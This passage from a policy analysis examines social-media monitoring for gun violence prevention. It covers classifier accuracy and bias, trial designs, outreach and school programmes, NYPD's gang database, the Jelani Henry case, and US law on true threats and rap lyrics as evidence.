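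The system still needs a trial on a random sample of everything it would scan. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues, 2026) reports such a trial for hate speech. Trained native speakers labelled 540,000 tweets sampled from all those posted publicly on a single day in September 2022. On average across eight languages, 0.29 percent were hateful and 0.025 percent were both hateful and violent. The best established detector for English had an average precision of 0.11, far above the 0.002 or so that a random order would give, but no threshold gave both high precision and high recall. GPT-5.1, a large language model, found most of the hateful tweets, but with very low precision.

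Many of the mistakes were merely crude posts. Among the 0.5 percent of tweets with the highest scores, 38 percent used profane or aggressive language without attacking a protected group. Feuds between young men from the same city would mostly fall outside this definition of hate, so these figures don't apply to firearm violence. But an outreach tool would have a similar problem, because it also has to pick out a rare serious post from many that contain swearing. Models stronger than GPT-5.1 have appeared since and may do better, but the serious posts they have to find are just as rare.

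### Errors that one score hides

The overall false-positive rate can hide large differences between groups. If a system wrongly flags 5 percent of harmless posts in standard English and 8 percent in African American English, the citywide rate will fall between the two. To detect a gap of that size reliably, testers would need about 1,100 harmless posts in each dialect, labelled by people who understand both. Differences between neighbourhoods can be hidden in the same way and need similar samples to detect. Comparing precision would be misleading, because precision will be higher in a neighbourhood with more aggressive posts even if its harmless posts are wrongly flagged just as often.

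A system can also score well while relying on irrelevant words. Zhong, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting and Reducing Bias in a High Stakes Domain*, rebuilt Chang's system and masked one word at a time to see which words its decisions depended on. In more than 10 percent of the tweets it flagged as aggressive, "a" or "on" was among the most influential words. They then inserted such words into tweets where they sounded natural. Adding "on" changed the system's label from non-aggressive to aggressive for about 36 of 800 tweets, and adding "a" did so for about 27.

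The word "on" may carry some real meaning, since it occurs in "smokin on" a dead rival, one of the insults the system was supposed to learn. But a teenager who writes "on" for any other reason also gets a higher score.

Zhong's team asked people with local knowledge to mark the words that made each tweet aggressive, then trained a new model to attend to those words. Its F1 for aggression was 43.0, only slightly above the rebuilt system's 41.3. But in 69 percent of cases, up from 54, the word that most influenced the model was one the experts had marked, and adding "on" now changed its classification of about 23 tweets. A buyer comparing only F1 scores would have missed these differences.

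The experts also came to doubt 39 of the 329 aggression labels, or 12 percent. If those labels are wrong and Chang's system flagged those tweets at the same rate as the others, its precision falls from 38 to about 34 percent. Precision could also rise, because the experts did not recheck the thousands of tweets with other labels, and some of the system's false alarms may have been aggressive.

The Columbia papers don't report whether the software detects anything that outreach workers miss, which is the comparison that would matter most to an outreach group. Some workers already read posts by hand, and they hear about disputes on the street. A system with excellent precision could therefore be useless if every correct alert concerned a feud that the workers were already mediating. In a simple test, each worker would write down every morning which disputes look dangerous, before seeing any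 alerts. Researchers could then count the alerts about disputes that were on nobody's list and check a few weeks later how many had turned serious.

### When a warning works

Suppose a worker gets an alert, visits a young man, and nobody is shot. The outcome looks the same whether the alert prevented a shooting or there was never going to be one.

Counting the shootings that follow alerts can make software look less or more accurate than it is. Suppose 100 alerts include four that would have ended in a shooting, and workers prevent two of those shootings. An evaluator who counts an alert as correct only if a shooting follows will find two correct alerts instead of four, so the software will look less accurate as workers prevent more shootings. If developers retrain it on those outcomes, the posts behind the two prevented shootings will be labeled harmless. Someone could also make the opposite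 mistake and count all 98 alerts not followed by a shooting as successes, although 96 of them would not have led to one anyway.

In a silent test, the software scores posts as they appear and stores its alerts with the time, but nobody sees them and workers carry on as before, so the alerts don't affect what happens. After a year, researchers compare the alerts with police and hospital records of shootings. This would also supply the missing figure for how often aggressive posts are followed by shootings. However, someone may die after an alert that nobody read. The test would not deprive anyone of help they would otherwise have had, but that might not console a family, and a project would need to decide beforehand whether to act on explicit threats. Running the software on an archive of old posts avoids this dilemma, provided that someone collected the posts as they appeared. Otherwise the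 archive will lack posts that users deleted, which may include threats they regretted.

Running the system without acting on its alerts tests the forecast but can't show whether acting on them saves lives. A staggered introduction can test that. Every neighbourhood eventually gets the tool, in random order, and researchers compare neighbourhoods that have it with those still waiting in the same months. A citywide surge in shootings like Chicago's in 2016 would affect both groups, whereas a before-and-after comparison would attribute it to the software. Feuds cross neighbourhood boundaries, so neighbourhoods on opposite sides of a known feud should get the tool at the same time.

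To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a 20 percent reduction in shootings, such a trial would need about 350 expected shootings in each group. Detecting a 10 percent reduction would take about 1,500. These figures are for independent shootings, but one shooting often provokes the next, so the number needed is higher. Chicago had more than 4,000 shooting victims in 2016 and could have supported a trial, but a mid-sized city would probably have to join with others.

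A group that gets more alerts than it can read could use a cheaper design. It could randomly choose which alerts with similar scores to follow up, then compare what happens in those disputes with what happens in the rest. Some alerts would go unread anyway, so random selection need not reduce the number followed up, but a worker who recognises a name in an alert that wasn't chosen will find it hard to ignore.

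### The case for a filter

People who build these tools can reasonably reply that a false alarm takes only a little reading time if a person reads every alert before anyone acts. Blandfort's team describes its system as a "pre-filtering mechanism" for social workers, and Chang's team wanted to spare outreach workers the irrelevant posts. Without the software, the same person would probably read almost none of the posts.

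Tonneau and colleagues assume that a moderator reviews 100 tweets an hour. At that speed, the 807 alerts from the first example take about eight hours, compared with 100 hours for all 10,000 posts. About 330 people would write 10,000 posts in a day if they all posted as often as Barnes did, so one reader working every day of the week could keep up with the alerts from a few hundred very active accounts. At the $20 an hour that Tonneau's team uses for English-language moderation, this would cost about $59,000 a year. Using three independent readers per post, as in the team's main simulation, would triple that cost.

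A reader who checks 100 posts an hour has 36 seconds for each. Reading a post in context, as the Columbia students did, takes much longer. If each alert took five minutes (a guess), the 807 alerts from one day of posts would take 67 hours to read, or about eight people working full time. A quick first look could discard the obvious mistakes, but only if the reader knows the neighbourhood well enough to recognise them.

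The filter argument also leaves out the posts that the filter removes. In the example, the reader never sees 357 of the 666 aggressive posts, however carefully they check the alerts. A filter should therefore flag more posts, but the amount of reading then rises steeply. *NaijaHate* (2024), a study of Nigerian Twitter, found that moderators could catch 60 percent of hateful tweets by reading the top-scoring 1 percent, about 9,200 a day. To catch 76 percent, they would have to read ten times as many. For most of the languages and countries in *HateDay* (2024), reading 1 percent caught only 20 to 40 percent of the hate, and catching more than 80 percent meant reading at least a tenth of everything posted.

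A filter can help people with limited time by ranking posts for review. In Tonneau's study, half the hateful tweets were in the top 3.2 percent by score, even though the models were poor at deciding which individual tweets were hateful. The team also multiplied each score by a measure of how many reactions the tweet had drawn in its first ten minutes, so that moderators would start with the tweets people were seeing. Two thirds of the hateful tweets had drawn none. An outreach group could also weight scores by reactions, but it would have to count them differently. A taunt with no likes can still be dangerous if the one person who reads it is the rival it names, so a reply from the other side should probably raise a post's rank more than a hundred likes from strangers.

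Even if a filter ranks well, the $59,000 might be better put towards another outreach worker, who would hear about some disputes that never appear in public posts. A staggered trial could compare the two options by giving some neighbourhoods the software and its reader, and others the same sum to spend on staff.

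## What outreach workers and schools do with an alert

Outreach workers in New York have been responding to risky posts since 2016, Chicago's public schools ran a similar programme, and many school districts buy social-media monitoring from companies. Only the evaluation of the Chicago programme counted shootings.

### What a worker can offer

Ransom (2018), in *'Interrupters' Peek at Social Media to Stop Street Violence*, describes how outreach workers respond to online threats at True2Life, a Staten Island group in the Cure Violence network. In one case, young men on Facebook were threatening someone they believed had helped detectives investigate a string of robberies. The workers found out that he hadn't and told the men, and the threats stopped. A classifier could have flagged the post, but to settle the dispute the workers needed information that wasn't online, and the men had to believe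 them.

In another case, Michael Perry, a supervisor there, saw a photograph of two teenage boys with handguns on their laps and recognised one as a childhood friend's son. The group contacted the father, and the picture came down. A week later someone shot the boy in the leg. Perry visited him in hospital and kept in touch. Taking down a picture may remove a provocation, but it doesn't take away a gun or address why a boy wants one.

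Asking someone to delete a post about a dead friend is harder. Young people on the South Side told Stuart and colleagues that they look at who posts after a death to see who is loyal to the dead person, and to them. A mourner who removes a post may look disloyal, so a worker would do better to offer company or counselling and ask the mourner to remove only details that put someone in danger, such as the place of a gathering.

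Practical help can matter as much as mediation. In *Been There, Done That, and Now I'm Giving Back*, Jones, Duckworth and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 mentors and administrators in violence-prevention programmes in Washington State. The interviewees described driving young people around to help them avoid dangerous situations and, in the worst cases, helping families move.

### Why the first two days

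Patton and colleagues propose offering grief counselling within two days of a tweet about a loss, because after a killing the victim's friends may want revenge but not yet have decided to take it. But the two days are counted from the tweet, and people post about loss long after a death. One young woman in Stuart's fieldwork, Bree, tried to post about a murdered friend every morning at 9:14, because he had died on 14 September. A system that sent an alert for every loss post would send one about her nearly every day, so a worker needs to know which deaths are recent.

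Stuart and colleagues suggested sending outreach groups a phone notification when mourning tweets in a neighbourhood pass a threshold. Because their method needs a day's worth of tweets, up to half of the two days could pass before anyone was notified.

Babic and colleagues also recommend acting within 24 to 48 hours, but they count from the moment a dispute becomes public. In London, when a fight was filmed on a Friday, people could be taking sides by Saturday morning, often before any adult knew about it. A school that reads its alerts on Monday would miss most of that period.

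### New York's E-Responder

The Citizens Crime Commission of New York City (2023), a nonprofit, developed E-Responder with researchers at New York University and the city's Cure Violence sites. E-Responder trains outreach workers to find, grade and respond to risky posts. Boasting about a crew is graded low risk. General threats, fight videos and vague plans for revenge are medium. Threats that name a person or place, taunts aimed at rivals and pictures with guns are high. Posts expressing grief can fall at any level. Unlike the aggression label in the Chicago datasets, this scale separates threats that name a person or place from general ones.

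Workers found the posts by looking through the profiles of people aged 16 to 25 for at least two hours a day, according to Ransom, and other young people sometimes tipped them off. In January 2018 the Commission was still waiting for Facebook's approval to use alert software it had developed.

The pilot compared four Cure Violence sites. Three received the training and a 12-week course for young people on using social media well, and the fourth received neither. A high school received only the course. Staff reported 154 risky posts, 94 percent of them from the three trained sites, an average of about 48 per trained site compared with nine at the fourth. The Commission concludes that training made workers better at recognising risk. The training may also have made them more likely to write down what they saw, since recording risky posts was part of the programme.

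The Commission also reports that workers at the trained sites judged 97 percent of their own interventions to have had positive outcomes, such as a calmer dispute, healthier grieving or the removal of a post. Nobody compared shootings at the four sites. The removal of the Staten Island gun photograph would count as a positive outcome, although the boy was shot a week later.

Knight, Sichel and colleagues (2023), in *Interruptions of Risky Online Behavior De-escalate Violent Conflict*, analysed 145 posts reported by 26 trained staff. The workers responded only online in 45 percent of cases, only in person in 24 percent, and both ways in 31 percent. The researchers had expected in-person responses to be more common for high-risk posts and to work better, but they found neither pattern. This doesn't show that a message is as good as a visit, because workers chose the method case by case and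 may have visited the people they thought a message wouldn't reach.

(Accounts differ on how long this took. The Commission says six months, and Knight and colleagues say six weeks. At six months, each worker reported about one post a month, and at six weeks about one a week.)

### Chicago's Connect and Redirect to Respect

Analysts in the Chicago school district's safety office used software to search students' public profiles for keywords, then judged from a post's text and pictures whether the student was at risk of violence. According to Ahmad's *CPS Looks For Gang Activity In Students' Facebook Posts*, the analysts quietly monitored more than 25,000 students at 24 schools over nearly four years and called in more than 700. The US Department of Justice paid for the pilot with a $2.2 million grant.

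The University of Chicago Crime Lab's *Connect & Redirect to Respect* (2019) describes what schools did after an alert. In less serious cases, a school safety manager met with the student. If there was a weapon or an imminent danger, the district brought in a police team. The team told students they were not in trouble, but it could refer matters to other officers for investigation. Students were then offered group or individual support, and the safety manager checked on them afterwards.

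Students whom analysts identified through social media were more likely to have been arrested before than those referred by teachers and other staff (42 percent of 349 students, against 27 percent of 788). They were also more often male (87 against 56 percent) and Black (85 against 78 percent, and 47 percent among students nobody referred). The Crime Lab had hoped that posts might instead reveal students who "fly under the radar". Without a count of mistaken referrals, it is impossible to say how much these differences reflect risk and how much they reflect the keywords or how the analysts read the posts.

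The evaluation compared all students in participating high schools with all students in similar schools outside the programme. The table shows the main results by time since a school joined the study.

| Outcome | Comparison schools | Difference in programme schools | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shooting victims per 1,000 students, year 1 | 2.9 | −0.4 | not given |
| Shooting victims per 1,000, year 2 | 8.3 | −2.4 | 0.13 |
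| Shooting victims per 1,000, year 3 | 17.0 | −5.1 | 0.14 |
| Out-of-school suspensions per student, year 2 | 0.52 | −0.30 | 0.016 |
| Out-of-school suspensions per student, year 3 | 0.41 | −0.18 | 0.078 |
| Share ever arrested, year 3 | 17.7% | +0.7 points | 0.49 |

(The shooting figures appear to be cumulative, which would explain why they rise so steeply.)

A drop of nearly 30 percent in shooting victims would be remarkable, but neither p-value meets the usual standard for statistical significance, and the study was too small to settle the question. Reliably detecting a drop of that size takes about 250 victims across two equal groups, and more if shootings cluster in certain schools, but the study had fewer than 230 over three years. The assignment was also only partly random, because the district chose five of the eight high schools that started the programme in the first year. The year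 3 figures depend entirely on schools from that first year.

The meetings alone also don't easily explain the size of the effect. If analysts called in about 28 of every 1,000 students, as Ahmad's figures imply, a difference of 5.1 victims per 1,000 means one shooting prevented for every five or six students called in. Heller and colleagues used a model based on police records to rank Chicagoans by risk, and only about one in eight of the 500 ranked highest was shot within 18 months. The Crime Lab suggests that preventing one shooting also prevents the retaliation that would have followed. That and chance could each account for part of the gap.

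The evidence on suspensions is statistically stronger but harder to interpret. The district meant the meetings to make suspensions unnecessary, so schools may have suspended fewer students without any change in how students behaved. Arrests did not fall, but students in the programme schools attended about three to six more days a year.

The Crime Lab interviewed 26 principals and other staff at 18 schools, and three quarters said their schools already monitored social media informally. The evaluation therefore compares monitoring by trained analysts with informal monitoring by busy teachers, and provides little evidence on how monitoring compares with no monitoring. Results for America's *Connect & Redirect to Respect Program* (2025) describes the programme in the past tense.

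### Monitoring that schools buy

Gaggle, the best-documented commercial product, monitors school-issued student accounts and devices rather than public posts. It scans them around the clock for signs of self-harm, bullying or violence. About 1,500 districts use it, according to New West Record, and GoGuardian and Securly sell similar services. A threat typed in a school document could trigger an alert, but an insult sent from a student's own phone to a Snapchat group normally would not.

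An algorithm flags material and sends a screenshot to Gaggle's reviewers, who alert the school if they think it may be serious. In an emergency, the reviewers phone school officials, and if nobody answers, they may ask the police to check on the student (Fortune, 2025).

Human review still leaves many false alarms. Gaggle sent the school district in Lawrence, Kansas, more than 1,200 alerts in ten months. School officials judged almost two thirds of them to be non-issues, and more than 200 of the false alarms came from homework, according to an Associated Press analysis carried by Fortune (2025). The companies don't publish their false-alarm rates. Lawrence's became public only because the district kept records and reporters requested them.

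Those records can't show how many threats Gaggle missed, because a message it never flags produces no record. To estimate that number, a district would have to compare its alerts with the fights, weapons and suicide attempts it learned about in other ways. A counsellor in Vancouver, Washington, told reporters that the system is good at catching self-harm, but that students find ways around it once they know it is flagging them.

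In one year, nearly 2,200 Vancouver students, about a tenth of the district, triggered an alert. The Lewiston Tribune (2025) reports that the share was about one in four at an arts school, where staff called in a student named Bryn over a short story with a mildly violent scene. Marketplace lists other alerts about thoughts of suicide, a scene for a school play and a remark about shooting hoops. The newspaper investigation found no independent research showing that the software measurably reduces suicide among students.

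Schools see some value even in false alerts. Chele Pierce, a counsellor in the district, told the Hechinger Report that an alert gives her a reason to meet a student she doesn't know and begin a relationship. That is a fair point when a counsellor with time to talk follows up on the alert, but a student called to the principal's office over a piece of fiction may learn to write less. Lightspeed, another company, told Teen Vogue that it combines AI with trained staff to limit false alerts. Gaggle also uses human reviewers, so human review doesn't guarantee accurate alerts.

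Stored alerts can leak. When reporters asked the Vancouver district for records, officials accidentally gave them almost 3,500 unredacted student documents, Newsday reports. The screenshots had no password, and some described suicide attempts. An outreach group that stored alerts about feuds and grief would hold equally sensitive material, and rivals could learn from a leak who had been talking to whom.

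### Online interruption in 2025 and 2026

Most of the recent work described by Abt and colleagues depends on people who already know whom to watch. Every day, Lorenzo Sanders of Peace for DC checks the social-media pages of the two men he considers the most dangerous in his area. He used to work with people aged 18 to 24 but now works with men from their mid-twenties to early forties, many of them recently out of prison, who influence the younger ones. A classifier trained on teenagers' posts would probably overlook these men, and he doesn't need software to read two pages.

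Other groups try to change what people post, or work on platforms that researchers have barely studied. Chicago CRED, an anti-violence organisation, runs an Instagram campaign in which rappers and local figures explain why "backdooring" (deceiving friends or relatives to rob or hurt them) is destructive. Patrick Young of Youth Advocate Partners promotes "Peace Guards", who are trained to spot conflicts inside games such as Roblox and Fortnite. Social Media Trust and Safety Labs, in Baltimore, collects and categorises local posts that could later be used to train language models. Abt and colleagues give no shooting figures for any of these efforts, and they say workers get little or no training in intervening in online conflicts as they happen.

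Their paper makes five recommendations:

- fund online outreach jobs for young people with local knowledge, as permanent posts rather than pilots;
- build early-warning systems that lead to help and not punishment;
- write national standards and training for interpreting posts;
- require platforms to work with local experts and pay for their knowledge;
- treat social media as a place to support young people as well as to reduce risk.

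In their shorter article, Abt and colleagues say that better coordination is needed, not more surveillance. Coordination would help, but some of the conditions they set are hard to meet together. They want consent, but a feud can involve people who have never met the outreach group and haven't agreed to anything. They also want short data retention, but testing whether alerts predict shootings requires keeping at least the scores and dates for months. A group could keep only those and delete the posts.

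National standards could cover procedure, such as who reads a post and when two people must agree, but not the meaning of a hand sign or nickname, which differs from one neighbourhood to the next. The evidence doesn't yet support the call for permanent funding, because E-Responder's published results don't include shootings. A city that paid for the jobs could at least introduce them in some areas before others, so that the areas could be compared.

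### Trust and being watched

In London, Babic and colleagues concluded that early warning came more from relationships than from monitoring, because most disputes escalated in private channels. Long-running hostility often involved no single post that could have triggered an alert. The researchers recommend paying for youth workers who know young people well enough to notice when pressure is building, and training teenagers to calm disputes among friends. A youth justice practitioner told them that one boy would rather listen to another 15-year-old than to an adult.

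Their evidence for this comes from interviews, many with people whose job is to build relationships, and they did not compare areas that monitored posts with areas that didn't. One of their own case studies lists monitoring early online signals among the things that might help. But their main reason is hard to dispute, since a teenager in a Snapchat group can tell an adult about a quarrel that doesn't appear in any public post.

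Mentors told Jones and colleagues that some young people trusted them at once because of shared experience, but others took between six months and a year. A worker with two days to act on an alert can't build trust from nothing. In the case of the gun photograph, True2Life could reach the family quickly because someone at True2Life already knew the father. Alerts are therefore much more useful when they concern people the worker knows, directly or through someone else, than when they concern strangers.

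The most serious objection to these alerts is that they could damage trust. If young people come to see outreach workers as people who watch them, they may stop talking to them, and the workers would lose information that posts don't contain. Many young people have reason to be wary. Stuart and colleagues note that people who have had contact with the criminal justice system often avoid institutions that keep records, including hospitals.

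Supporters of these tools can answer that workers already read the posts. Chang and colleagues say that some outreach workers "manually scour online spaces", and E-Responder made this reading part of the job. Uptown Radio followed one E-Responder worker as he scrolled through Facebook. His own page was full of messages such as "Put the guns down", so anyone who looked him up could see what he stood for. Stuart and colleagues add that if researchers and community groups refuse to develop such tools, they leave that work to the police.

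Reading young people's posts isn't new, but software changes how much is read and who reads it. A neighbour who has followed a page for years will usually forget most of what he sees, whereas a system that scans every account in a neighbourhood keeps a record that others can ask for, including posts by people the worker has never met. The mentors in Washington State also discuss cases with probation officers, sometimes to stop a young person being punished for a minor breach. Their clients apparently accept this, perhaps because they know about it and have seen it help them.

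Nobody has measured whether monitoring damages trust. Jones and colleagues interviewed mentors but not the young people they mentored. Attendance rose in Chicago's programme schools, so the monitoring didn't visibly drive students away, but students who didn't know about it wouldn't stay away because of it. An outreach group could learn more by telling its clients exactly what it reads and who can see it, then recording how many still answer its calls six months later.

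## Police use, the law and the harm of misreading

New York police were reading teenagers' posts several years before the city's outreach workers trained to do so. Commissioner Ray Kelly formed a social-media unit in August 2011, and the department issued rules for this work a year later. According to MuckRock's *NYPD social media policy allows officers to create fake accounts*, officers don't need approval to read public posts but do need it before logging in under an online alias. If a detective misreads a post, its author can go to jail.

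### From reading posts to conspiracy cases

In October 2012 Kelly announced Operation Crew Cut, which doubled the department's gang division to about 300 detectives. It targeted "crews", loose groups of young people from the same block or housing project, and detectives followed their quarrels online. Colorlines' *How Police Are Using Social Media to Lock Up Harlem Teens*, quoting The Verge, reports that the authorities also made fake accounts and befriended teenagers to get around their privacy settings.

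Conspiracy law makes social-media material valuable to prosecutors. They have to prove that people agreed to commit a crime and that at least one of them took a step towards it, but not that every defendant took part in the violence. A boast, a group photograph or a message about a rival can help to show the agreement. In 2014 police arrested 103 alleged gang members from Harlem public housing after monitoring their social media for four years. Patton, Brunton and colleagues (2017) use this case in *Stop and Frisk Online* to argue that digital policing can carry everyday racism into criminal cases. Colorlines reports that one indictment discussed the activity of crew members as young as ten.

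London's Metropolitan Police pay particular attention to drill music. Their Project Alpha team looks for gang-related content and asks platforms to remove what it considers dangerous. In the year to May 2022, police asked platforms and streaming services to review music 286 times, always drill, and the companies took material down in 255 cases, according to figures obtained by Meta's Oversight Board. The Board, which reviews Meta's decisions about content, examined one request about a track by the rapper Chinx (OS) that referred to a shooting. Instagram had removed the track as a veiled threat, but the Board reversed the decision because it saw too little evidence of a credible threat.

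Chicago's Strategic Subject List, often mentioned alongside these programmes, scored people by their police records, such as arrests and past shootings, not by their posts. A 2016 evaluation by the RAND Corporation found that people on an early version were no less likely to be shot than similar people not on it, but were more likely to be arrested for a shooting. Police seem to have used the list more to find suspects after shootings than to prevent shootings. The department abandoned it in 2019.

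### New York's gang database

The New York police have kept a Criminal Group Database, usually called the gang database, since 2013. The city's police inspector general examined it in *An Investigation into NYPD's Criminal Group Database* (New York City Department of Investigation, 2023). In December 2022 the database listed 16,141 people, 99 percent of them Black or Hispanic.

Detectives could list anyone who admitted to belonging to a gang, and a post on the person's own account counted as an admission. In some files, the only admission was the use of certain emoji or a photograph taken with known gang members. A police representative told the inspectors that writing "Happy Birthday" on a gang member's Facebook page could make someone a "known associate". That alone was not enough to list someone, but spending time at a "known location" could be the second criterion. For two of the minors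 whose files the inspectors read, that location was the public housing where they lived.

Ordinary conduct could also count for more once it was posted online. The inspectors wrote that someone who flashed a gang's hand sign in the street would probably not have qualified, but that a posted photograph of the same gesture could satisfy two criteria. An officer would also need to notice whether the sign was upside down, since that can change its meaning.

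In October 2023 the police dropped the criteria for associates and locations but kept the one for a person's own posts. A follow-up, *DOI's Office of the Inspector General for the NYPD Reviews NYPD's Response* (New York City Department of Investigation, 2025), covered the 148 people added between then and June 2024:

| Basis for listing | People |
|---|---|
| Their own social-media posts alone | 97 |
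| Posts and other sources | 7 |
| Two sources, usually police officers | 31 |
| A statement to the police | 13 |

Posts played a part in 70 percent of the new entries, and 80 of the 148 people were under 18. The table doesn't include a count of mistakes. The inspectors relied on the officers' descriptions because the images in the files were too small to judge. No comparable figure exists for the whole database, because the 10,326 admissions counted in 2023 include statements made to officers.

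The entries that relied on sources were hardly more convincing. Nineteen of the 31 narratives looked cut and pasted, and one officer had left the wrong name in the text. The police had agreed to tell parents within 60 days that a child was on the list, unless that would compromise an investigation, but the inspectors found that the police had completed no notifications.

Entries on the police gang list come up for review after two years for minors and three for adults. In 2025 the police found 3,846 entries that software had failed to queue for review. Officers reviewed them and removed 3,478, or 90 percent. The removals don't show that those people were never in gangs, because the review tests whether someone has a recent arrest of certain kinds, is on probation or parole, or is in custody. But until they were removed, any uniformed officer who searched for one of them would have seen a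 gang's name in the results. By October 2025 the list was down to 8,563 people.

The 2023 investigation found no evidence that being listed had harmed anyone. It gave several possible reasons, including that there was no harm, that other police systems hold the same information, and that people did not know they were listed. The last matters because a young man who doesn't know he is listed can't connect a police stop to the list.

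In April 2025 civil-rights groups sued New York City over its gang database, claiming it violates free speech, equal protection and the ban on unreasonable searches. The *First Amended Class Action Complaint* names Devone Rice, Tyzjay Davis and Quamari McAllister as plaintiffs. Bloomberg Law's *Black New Yorkers' 'Gang' Database Lawsuit Hits Pseudonym Snag* (2025) reports that Judge Brian Cogan initially refused to let the case proceed as a class action and told the plaintiffs to drop their pseudonyms. He then declined to dismiss the suit, according to Legal Aid Society's *Plaintiffs Defeat City's Motion to Dismiss* (2026). That ruling did not decide whether the database is constitutional.

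### Which steps are automated

Most of the judgement in New York's system still comes from people, while software does much of the collecting. Two policies that the department updated in February 2026, NYPD's *Social Network Analysis Tools* (2026) and NYPD's *Criminal Group Database* (2026), divide the work like this:

| Step | Who or what does it |
|---|---|
| Searching public profiles and mapping connections | Software from ShadowDragon and Voyager Labs |
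| Keeping copies of posts that users may delete | The same software |
| Judging whether a post admits gang membership | An officer, then a supervisor, then the social-media team and its supervisor |
| Entering a name in the gang database | An officer, by hand |
| Giving notice that an entry is due for review | Software |
| Deciding whether the name stays | An officer |

The police don't seek a court's permission to use the search tools. Under their policy, a result can generate leads but can't by itself justify an arrest or a search warrant. Meta sued Voyager Labs in 2023, accusing it of using fake accounts to collect Facebook users' data.

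Earlier drafts of both policies said the technology did not use artificial intelligence or machine learning. The department deleted that sentence from the final versions, explaining that neither term has a standard definition. The deletion doesn't prove that the tools score posts for aggression, and neither policy describes software that forecasts shootings, but New Yorkers no longer have the department's assurance that the technology doesn't use AI or machine learning.

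Elsewhere in the United States, automated scoring of social-media posts has reached government. *Stop the Chill* (2026), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, describes systems built for law enforcement that classify posts as positive, negative or threatening. It adds that the immigration enforcement agency sought contracts in 2025 for AI to monitor sentiment on social media. Crime-centre software now lets police combine "immense amounts of data", according to Anderson's *Flock is catching flak* (2026), so they can also link online material to other records.

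### The case of Jelani Henry

Jelani Henry and his older brother Asheem grew up on 129th Street in Harlem. Ben Popper told their story in The Verge, in an article reposted by The Social Media Spider as *How the NYPD is using social media* (2014). Police arrested Asheem first. Five months later, in April 2012, they arrested Jelani, then 19, over a shooting that wounded two people outside a Harlem housing development.

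Prosecutors charged Jelani Henry with two counts of attempted murder. According to The Nation's *How Social-Media Surveillance of Teenagers Led to a New Kind of Policing*, the police cited an eyewitness account and his Facebook "likes" on photographs of Goodfellas, a local crew. A judge denied him bail, and he went to Rikers Island, New York City's main jail. He refused a plea deal, according to Daily Kos' *Jelani Henry* (2014), and stayed there for 19 months. The case was dismissed, but he was then charged with assault over a fight in jail, in which Daily Kos says he was defending himself.

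Henry sued the city, saying he had taken no part in the shooting and had not been there. In 2016 the city settled for $560,000, a little under $1,000 for each day he had spent in custody.

Some retellings, including the one on Daily Kos, say that he was charged because of the likes, though the eyewitness account may have counted for more with the judge. But the likes helped the police to treat him as part of a crew, and his supposed membership made it seem more plausible that he had fired at its rivals. Both inferences are unreliable, since a teenager may like a picture because a friend, neighbour or relative is in it, and most members of a crew did not commit any particular shooting. Andrew Laufer, a lawyer who has represented wrongly arrested teenagers, told The Verge that social media and conspiracy law together make "a dragnet that can bring almost anybody in".

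No classifier was involved. Software that maps connections would have found the same likes, along with those of everyone else on the block.

### When a threat is a crime

The US Constitution protects much violent talk but not "true threats", which the Supreme Court described in *Virginia v. Black* (2003) as statements meant to convey a serious intention to commit unlawful violence against a particular person or group. The speaker need not plan to carry out the violence, because the law also protects people from the fear that a threat causes. Jokes and exaggeration are not true threats. In 1969 the Court threw out the conviction of a protester who had said that if the army gave him a rifle, the first man he wanted in his sights was President Johnson.

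In *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), the Supreme Court ruled that to convict someone of making threats, prosecutors must show that the speaker was at least reckless, meaning that he knew there was a substantial risk that others would take his words as a threat of violence and went ahead anyway. Billy Counterman had sent hundreds of Facebook messages to a singer he had never met, making new accounts when she blocked him. Colorado had convicted him by asking only how a reasonable person would take the messages, which the Court held was not enough.

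Suppose two teenagers post the same drill lyric about a rival block. One assumes everyone will recognise the song, while the other knows the rivals will take it as a warning and posts it for that reason. Only the second teenager could be guilty of making a true threat, but a classifier based only on the text gives both posts the same score.

More accurate software would not fix this. The Chicago classifiers learned from labels that record how readers understood a post, so at best their scores estimate how another reader would understand it. The Court found a similar test insufficient in Counterman's case. A system that also reads the author's history might find an earlier reply telling him that a post had frightened someone. The reply would then be the evidence, and the score would only have helped an investigator find it. A warning from an outreach worker could also later help prove that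 a young man knew how his posts sounded.

The rule in *Counterman* limits punishment for the words themselves, but it doesn't stop police from reading a post, treating it as an admission of gang membership, or offering it in court as evidence of another crime. The rule would not have helped Jelani Henry, whose likes threatened nobody.

### Rap lyrics as evidence

Prosecutors have used lyrics as confessions, proof of gang membership and signs of a violent character. Jurors may mistake a character in a song for its author. In *State v. Skinner* (2014), New Jersey prosecutors read a jury 13 pages of violent lyrics that a man accused of attempted murder had written, many of them long before the shooting. The state's highest court ruled that his trial was unfair, and that jurors may hear lyrics only if they are strongly connected to the details of the crime.

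Experiments suggest that a lyric's genre label affects how people judge it. In the 1990s the psychologist Carrie Fried gave people the words of an old folk song about killing a lawman. Those who thought it was rap found it more offensive and threatening than those who thought it was country. Dunbar, Kubrin and Scurich found much the same in 2016. Because the words were identical, the difference must have come from the label, though the participants were not jurors weighing a whole case.

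A California law in force since 2023 requires judges to consider this kind of prejudice before admitting creative work, and Louisiana passed its own restrictions that year. Members of Congress have introduced a federal bill, the RAP Act, and the campaign Art Not Evidence has called for a similar law in Britain. None of these measures would exclude every lyric, and some lyrics belong in court. If a song describes a detail of a killing that only someone present could know, the jury should hear it. In the Jacksonville feud, a song mattered because it gave the man it mocked a motive, whatever its author meant.

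### Credible threats and convictions

Some dangers call for the police. If a young man posts that he is on his way to a named address with a gun, an outreach worker can phone him or warn the target, but only the police can stop his car and take the gun. Even Abt and colleagues accept a police role in such cases.

Posts also help to convict killers. Instagram posts were key evidence in the Jacksonville murder investigation, according to Abt and colleagues. Witnesses to gang shootings are often too afraid to testify, and saved posts can provide evidence that doesn't depend on them. When the police arrest nobody, the victim's friends have more reason to take revenge. Most of the people who would benefit if the police solved more of these cases live in the same neighbourhoods as the people under surveillance.

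The police argue that a central list also helps. They told the inspectors that if a member of one gang is shot, knowing his affiliation lets them send patrols to places where his friends might retaliate. Without a list, this knowledge can disappear when a local detective retires. In its reply to the inspector general, NYPD (2023) attributes a substantial share of the city's gun violence to gangs.

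The best evidence that such policing reduces violence comes from a study of large gang arrests in New York by the economist Aaron Chalfin and his colleagues. They found that gun violence in and around the affected public housing fell by about a third in the following year. Conspiracy cases of that kind often used social-media evidence. But the study measured the effect of arresting many people at once, so it can't show how much the posts contributed or whether detectives could have made the cases with fewer defendants.

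### The cost of being watched

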